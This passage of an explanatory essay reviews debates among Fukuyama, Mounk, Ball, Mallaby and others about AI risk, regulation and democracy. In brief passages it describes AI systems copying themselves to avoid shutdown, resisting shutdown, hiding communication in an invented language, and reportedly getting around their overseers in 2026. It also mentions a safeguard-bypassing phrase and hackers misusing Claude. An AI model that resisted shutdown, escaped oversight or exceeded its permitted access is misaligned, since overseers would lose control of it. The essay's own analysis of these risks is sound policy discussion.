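One reader who replied in Persuasion made a similar argument about governments, writing that they will program their responses to hypersonic missiles or swarms of drones in advance because no president could gather advisers fast enough. Fukuyama saw the same pressure in the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Any limit on what an AI agent may decide could slow a country down, and he told Mounk that this had made him "kind of pessimistic." The podcast version of Fukuyama's essay was subtitled "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines."

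The delegation problem explains why people might give AI too much power, but not why an AI would use that power to kill everyone. For that, Fukuyama relied on familiar scenarios, such as AI systems inventing a language only they understand or copying themselves onto other computers before anyone can shut them down. Soares offers a reason why a system might resist shutdown. Fukuyama can predict serious accidents without such a theory, but he needs something like it to predict extinction.

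Four months later, Fukuyama argued that even superintelligence wouldn't produce explosive growth. The two views are consistent because building things takes more cooperation than breaking them. Building Fukuyama's water system requires persuading people, but an AI agent that already controls a power grid could cause a blackout without persuading anyone. Fukuyama had told Walker that a machine would probably lack the political understanding to design a better system than liberal democracy, but he also suspected that people would give machines power over life and death anyway.

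The two views still conflict in one respect. If inventing things requires slow trial and error with real materials, as Fukuyama says, a hostile AI would face the same delays in building weapons or factories. That makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it does little to prevent the gradual handover he fears, because people would already have built the weapons and power grids.

### Human misuse and computer security

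In a long reply under the column, a commenter signing as Jerry Kaplan called Fukuyama's warning about extinction "a wild exaggeration." He wrote that AI doesn't want anything and can't go rogue in the usual sense. He saw it as a powerful tool that malicious people and hostile governments would misuse, but that defenders could use too. He wrote that AI agents were "pretty much nowhere yet" and would take 10 to 20 years to mature, leaving plenty of time to test them. He recommended Gary Marcus for a more level-headed view.

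Kaplan was right that AI doesn't need to turn against people to be dangerous, and his point about defense is a useful correction to talk of helplessness. But his main objection doesn't address the delegation problem. In the example above, the officer has lost control of the drones even though they don't want anything. Kaplan's timetable was also too slow, given how soon programmers were relying on coding agents. He wrote that only a fool would let an agent make arbitrary financial commitments, which is probably true, but Fukuyama worries that competition will make doing so look necessary.

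Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, is closer to Kaplan. In *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*, an episode of Fukuyama's podcast, he discussed how the latest advances in AI threaten computer security. The episode description calls these threats "much more dangerous and urgent" than the existential threats that many people fear. The case for urgency is strong, because criminals don't need superintelligence to break into computers with AI. It is harder to see how security threats could be more dangerous than extinction, unless extinction is very unlikely.

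According to Derek Thompson's podcast Plain English, on which Stamos also appeared, some of the most advanced AI models broke through security barriers in the summer of 2026 and got around the people overseeing them. This makes Kaplan's claim that AI can't go rogue hard to defend, but it doesn't show that such models would try to destroy humanity. Stamos's concern overlaps with Soares's. To run where nobody could find it, an AI would need to break into computers or rent them under a false name, so better security would help against both criminals and the runaway AI that Soares describes.

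## Who do they think should control AI, and what is at stake for democracy?

Fukuyama wants a government regulator for AI. Dean Ball, a guest on The Good Fight, is more worried about what a government would do with control over AI. Mounk shares both concerns, and told Ball he feared the dilemma "really doesn't have a very good answer."

### Fukuyama's regulator

Fukuyama called for a regulator in his 2026 Persuasion essay, *We Need an AI Regulator*. He probably published it around June, because a reader's reply mentioned Trump's "chaotic intervention against Anthropic," the company that makes Claude, and the government restricted two of Anthropic's models that month.

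A regulator could ease the competitive pressure behind the delegation problem he had described a year earlier. If the same rule applied to every American company, none would fall behind the others by being cautious, though Chinese competitors could still ignore it.

The United States had no such system in June 2026. *Leviathan Waking*, an article in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary program for testing advanced models in the 30 days before release. The order expressly gave officials no authority to require a license. The Hoover Institution reports that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

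Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in the online magazine Lawfare that officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable about three weeks later (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*).

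The reader who brought up this episode feared that democracies would copy authoritarian governments to keep up with AI. The dangers they listed included licensing, approval of models before release, wide discretion for security agencies and emergency decisions by the executive. They found this ironic because Fukuyama became famous for arguing that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. The reader accepted that democracies need to act quickly, but thought the real challenge was to stay accountable while doing so.

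The items on that list differ a lot. Democracies already license doctors and approve drugs under published rules that people can challenge in court. Emergency orders are much harder to challenge in time, and the June order looks more like one of those. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that few if any rules limit how far the state can intervene in AI companies' business. A law that spelled out a regulator's powers and gave companies a right of appeal could therefore make the government less arbitrary.

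That depends on who runs the regulator. In July 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute warned that an agency approving AI models would probably punish companies the government disliked. It considered the risk especially high for AI because people use it to express themselves. Another of Fukuyama's readers worried about the opposite abuse, writing in Persuasion that almost the whole government had been captured by private interests, including some of the technology executives it would have to regulate.

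Fukuyama's opinion of Trump strengthens these objections. The summary of his November 2026 interview, *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost* (Dalmia 2026), accuses Trump of "repatrimonializing the state," or running it as if it were his personal property. Such a president could use a regulator to reward friends and threaten critics. However, *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (Bauer 2026) reports that Fukuyama thinks the years after Trump may bring civil service reforms that were previously out of reach. A regulator would be safer after those reforms, but companies will release many more models before then.

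### Anthropic and the Department of War

Ball used to work for the Trump administration, where he was the main drafter of its AI Action Plan. He and Mounk had already recorded a conversation about regulation when a dispute broke out between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. They added a discussion of the dispute to the episode, which Mounk released in March 2026.

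According to Ball, Anthropic signed a contract in June 2024, under President Biden, that let the military use Claude for classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. The contract restricted mass surveillance of Americans and the use of weapons that identify, track and kill people without any human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept these restrictions nearly unchanged. That fall, Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, decided the terms were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic gave way on some points but not on the two restrictions.

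The department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk rather than simply canceling the contract. The label stops military contractors from using Claude. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dates the declaration to February 27, 2026. When Ball spoke to Mounk, it was still unclear whether contractors had to give up Claude altogether or only in their military work. Mounk called the step extraordinary because the government usually reserves the label for companies like Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls. He expected Anthropic to sue and thought it might well win.

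Ball explained why the restriction on surveillance matters even though the government generally needs a warrant to tap an American's phone. The government can often buy personal data from commercial vendors, and national security law doesn't count analyzing such data as surveillance. The cost of paying somebody to do the analysis protected most people. If an analyst who earns $100,000 a year can keep track of ten people, following a million would take 100,000 analysts and cost $10 billion a year. If an AI agent could do the work for ten cents per person per day, the cost would fall to about $37 million a year. Mounk concluded that the laws could stop serving their purpose without being changed.

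He also explained why nuclear weapons are a poor guide to who should control AI. A president can destroy much of the world with them, but can't use them to watch citizens or manipulate public opinion. AI could help with both, which is a reason to keep it away from the government. But Mounk didn't want a few private individuals to control technology that could hack into a nuclear weapons program.

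Ball would leave AI in private hands, with light regulation. He told Mounk that chatbots and coding agents had become a large part of how he expresses himself, so a government that decided how models behave and monitored their use would threaten free speech. He compared this to a government that owned every bank and could see and block any payment. He thought many Americans would feel they were no longer free.

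The bank comparison is a good argument against government ownership of AI but a much weaker one against regulation, because governments regulate private banks closely and people can still spend their money as they like. The Anthropic dispute doesn't show that private control protects citizens, either. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance, but another company might agree. Only Congress can close the gap in the law for all companies, by limiting what the government may do with the data it buys.

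### Ball on regulating an uncertain technology

Ball starts with two existing American institutions, a market that rewards companies for developing AI quickly and liability law that lets people sue companies that harm them. He would wait to see which harms these fail to prevent, then pass narrow laws against those. He argues that every law about AI contains assumptions about what AI is, and that even the smartest people usually guess wrong.

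Ball's example is the European Union's AI Act. Legislators wrote most of it before ChatGPT came out, when a typical AI system did one job, such as predicting whether a loan applicant would repay. They paid special attention to the "consequential decision," such as a bank's decision to accept or reject an applicant. Ball said an insurance company might now have ten thousand uses for a single language model. An employee might ask it to summarize a medical file, look up a policy and draft a letter to the customer. Each of these could affect the outcome, and it is hard to say which one is the consequential decision.

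Mounk was also skeptical of European hopes for the law. Carmakers often follow EU rules everywhere because making different cars for different markets is too expensive, and some Europeans expect AI companies to do the same. Mounk said that Europe has few significant AI companies, and that an engineered virus wouldn't stop at its border. Ball thought the rules for companies that use AI would mostly hurt Europe's own economy, but he said Europeans had already softened their approach.

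Ball, who draws on the conservative philosophers Edmund Burke and Michael Oakeshott, says he is torn because he dislikes change, particularly when governments impose it, but thinks stagnation is worse. Mounk remarks that the two American parties have partly swapped roles, with many Republicans now wanting to speed up technological change and a significant part of the left instinctively opposing it.

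Mounk's best objection was that liability works poorly for disasters. It works for cars because a company that sells a dangerous one has to pay its victims and can afford to. Bankrupting a company that caused a catastrophic pandemic would not help the people who died. Suppose 300 companies build powerful models, and each company has a 0.1 percent chance of causing such a pandemic. No company would worry much about so small a risk, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic is about 26 percent.

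Ball agreed that liability fails here, so he supports SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they measure and reduce catastrophic risks. He expects these disclosures to strengthen liability too, because a court could compare a careless company's precautions with those its competitors had published. He also favors defenses outside AI, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities.

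Mounk objected that a disclosure law would reveal the danger without giving anyone the power to prevent the release. If a chatbot could teach almost anyone to make a deadly virus, and nobody could reliably stop it from doing so, he thought the only safe policy would be to make sure the model didn't exist. Ball accepted that if risks become severe enough, the government or a private body it approves might have to test companies' safeguards independently.

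That brings him much closer to Fukuyama, but it also makes waiting a problem. The auditors would need enough expertise to contradict a leading AI company, and an agency can't hire and train such people in the few weeks after a bad test result. Fukuyama's interest in state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is relevant here. Both men object to rigid rules, but Ball is mainly concerned with rules that slow down companies. In his conversation with Bauer, Fukuyama discussed how excessive procedure hampers American government and drives voters toward populists.

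Removing procedure is also risky, because an agency that can act quickly against a dangerous model can act just as quickly against a company the president dislikes. Ball's fears are a better reason to put strong legal limits on Fukuyama's regulator than to have no regulator, since the government moved against Anthropic twice in 2026 while it had no licensing system.

### Mallaby on developers and open-weight models

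In April 2026, Mounk asked the journalist Sebastian Mallaby why people who think AI could destroy the world keep building it. Mallaby answered that concern about safety helped start the leading companies. Two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on AI safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival to DeepMind, and people who thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough left to found Anthropic. Mallaby thinks developers are an extreme example of how everyone treats technology. In his view, people fear it but accept the risk, since they would otherwise still live in caves.

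Mallaby's history explains the race better than his remark about human nature does. Each group thought AI would be safer if that group led the field, but by joining the race it gave its rivals another reason to hurry. Good intentions can therefore speed up a race, and a company's concern about safety is a poor substitute for outside control. Mallaby wants a body that tests models before their release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, more research on making AI do what people want, and a ban on open-weight versions of the most powerful models.

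Mallaby called open models "ridiculously dangerous" because nobody can take them back. His example was a recent attack in Mexico, in which hackers used Claude and, to a lesser extent, ChatGPT to steal the electoral records of nearly the whole population. Once the companies discovered the attack, they could shut it down because the models ran on servers they controlled. If the hackers had downloaded a model to their own computers, no company could have cut them off. He also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had once found a phrase that got around the safeguards of every leading model, and that the companies fixed the flaw. Such a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded.

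The Mexican example has limits. Company control of the closed models made it possible to stop the attack, but the hackers still got the records.

Mounk pointed out that open models make AI cheaper and would let a publisher, for example, index a confidential manuscript without sending the text to an AI company. He added that companies slightly behind the leaders have a commercial reason to release their models openly, since few customers will pay a premium for a second-best model.

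Mallaby would allow small academic models and ban only the most powerful models. The ban's effect would depend heavily on how the law defines "most powerful". If it covers only the best models of the day, a company could wait a year and then release a model as dangerous as one previously banned. If it sets a fixed level of ability, it will cover more and more models as the technology improves. A ban would also leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies, where the government could monitor its use more easily. Ball's worries about surveillance and free speech apply there too.

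Any ban would need China's cooperation, because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models. Mallaby had just spent eight days in China and thought an agreement was more likely than American officials assume. Researchers there were warning people not to install OpenClaw, an agent that takes over much of a user's computer, while people lined up outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent for help installing it. The government eventually advised against installing it. Mallaby suggested that Britain and other middle powers begin talks now and complete them once there is a new American president.

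This evidence is encouraging but thin, since telling citizens not to install a program is easier than stopping successful companies from releasing one. Mallaby's doubts about Trump fit later events better. In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called for regulation and said that Trump opposed it but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

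### Elections, public debate and deliberation

In December 2025, Kelly Born of the Packard Foundation described AI's effects on democracy to Mounk as a set of concentric circles. Elections are at the center, followed by government, political culture, the supply of information, the economy, relations between countries and finally threats to human survival. She thinks people often talk past each other because they jump from one circle to another.

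AI already helps election officials find polling places and check addresses, but criminals can also use it to write them convincing phishing emails. She thinks the benefits of AI in government probably outweigh the drawbacks. The State Department reported spending about 60 percent less time on requests for public records. A Stanford group helped San Francisco examine the reports it had to file with the federal government and found that nobody used or reviewed about 35 percent of them. But she also recalls that a system Michigan deployed in 2013 to screen unemployment benefits made so many mistakes that it drove people into bankruptcy.

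Mounk said governments should compare AI with the officials it would replace, who are also biased and often slow. That standard is sensible when somebody can measure both, but it doesn't settle his other question of whether citizens still govern themselves when a system nobody fully understands makes the decisions.

He also worried about an arms race. A department store's lawyers used to dismiss implausible complaints easily, but customers now send them sophisticated letters written with AI. Opponents of a building project could do the same to a government agency, which must invite and consider public comments on many of its decisions. Born said this process was already broken. She described a future in which citizens' AI agents flood the government with comments and the government's agents screen them. She said some groups were looking for a better process to replace it.

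Born is more concerned about "learned nihilism," in which people stop believing that anything is true, than about fake videos changing people's votes. Most voters are already firmly on one side, but if people stop believing anything, a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a fake. Mounk feared that chatbots would tell both progressives and conservatives that they were obviously right. If developers instead imposed a common account of the facts, someone in Silicon Valley would be choosing everyone's political values.

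Middleware is one way to avoid leaving that choice to Silicon Valley. It is independent software that sits between a platform and its users and lets them choose who filters what they see. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, and Richard Reisman, a technologist, wrote about it for Persuasion. One person might pick a service run by a newspaper and another a service run by a church, and the platform would show each person posts in the order their service recommends. A reader's comment in Persuasion applies a similar idea to AI agents, proposing an open market in agents that work for their users, with outside auditors to check them.

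Middleware would weaken the platforms' power over public debate, but it wouldn't necessarily give citizens a shared set of facts. Many people would never change the default, and others would choose filters that confirm what they already believe. Platforms would also have to open their systems to outside companies, which would create new privacy risks for users.

Deliberation addresses that weakness more directly by bringing people who disagree into the same conversation. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, is known for deliberative polling, in which organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, have them discuss it in small groups and then survey them again. He talked about AI's role in deliberation with Fukuyama in *Jim Fishkin on Deliberation and Democracy*, an episode that the podcast directory My Podcast Data dates to November 24, 2025.

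AI could moderate the groups. A thousand participants in groups of ten need a hundred human moderators, while software could call on speakers and encourage quiet participants in every group at once. But a bias in the software would push all hundred groups in the same direction, whereas the biases of a hundred human moderators might partly cancel out.

Fukuyama and Fishkin also discussed how to keep deliberation from obstructing public infrastructure. AI makes it cheaper to consult people, but consulting them can still delay a project. Even if a thousand citizens spend a weekend working out a sensible route for a railway, opponents can use a chatbot to draft objections and challenge the route in court unless the citizens' recommendation carries some legal weight.
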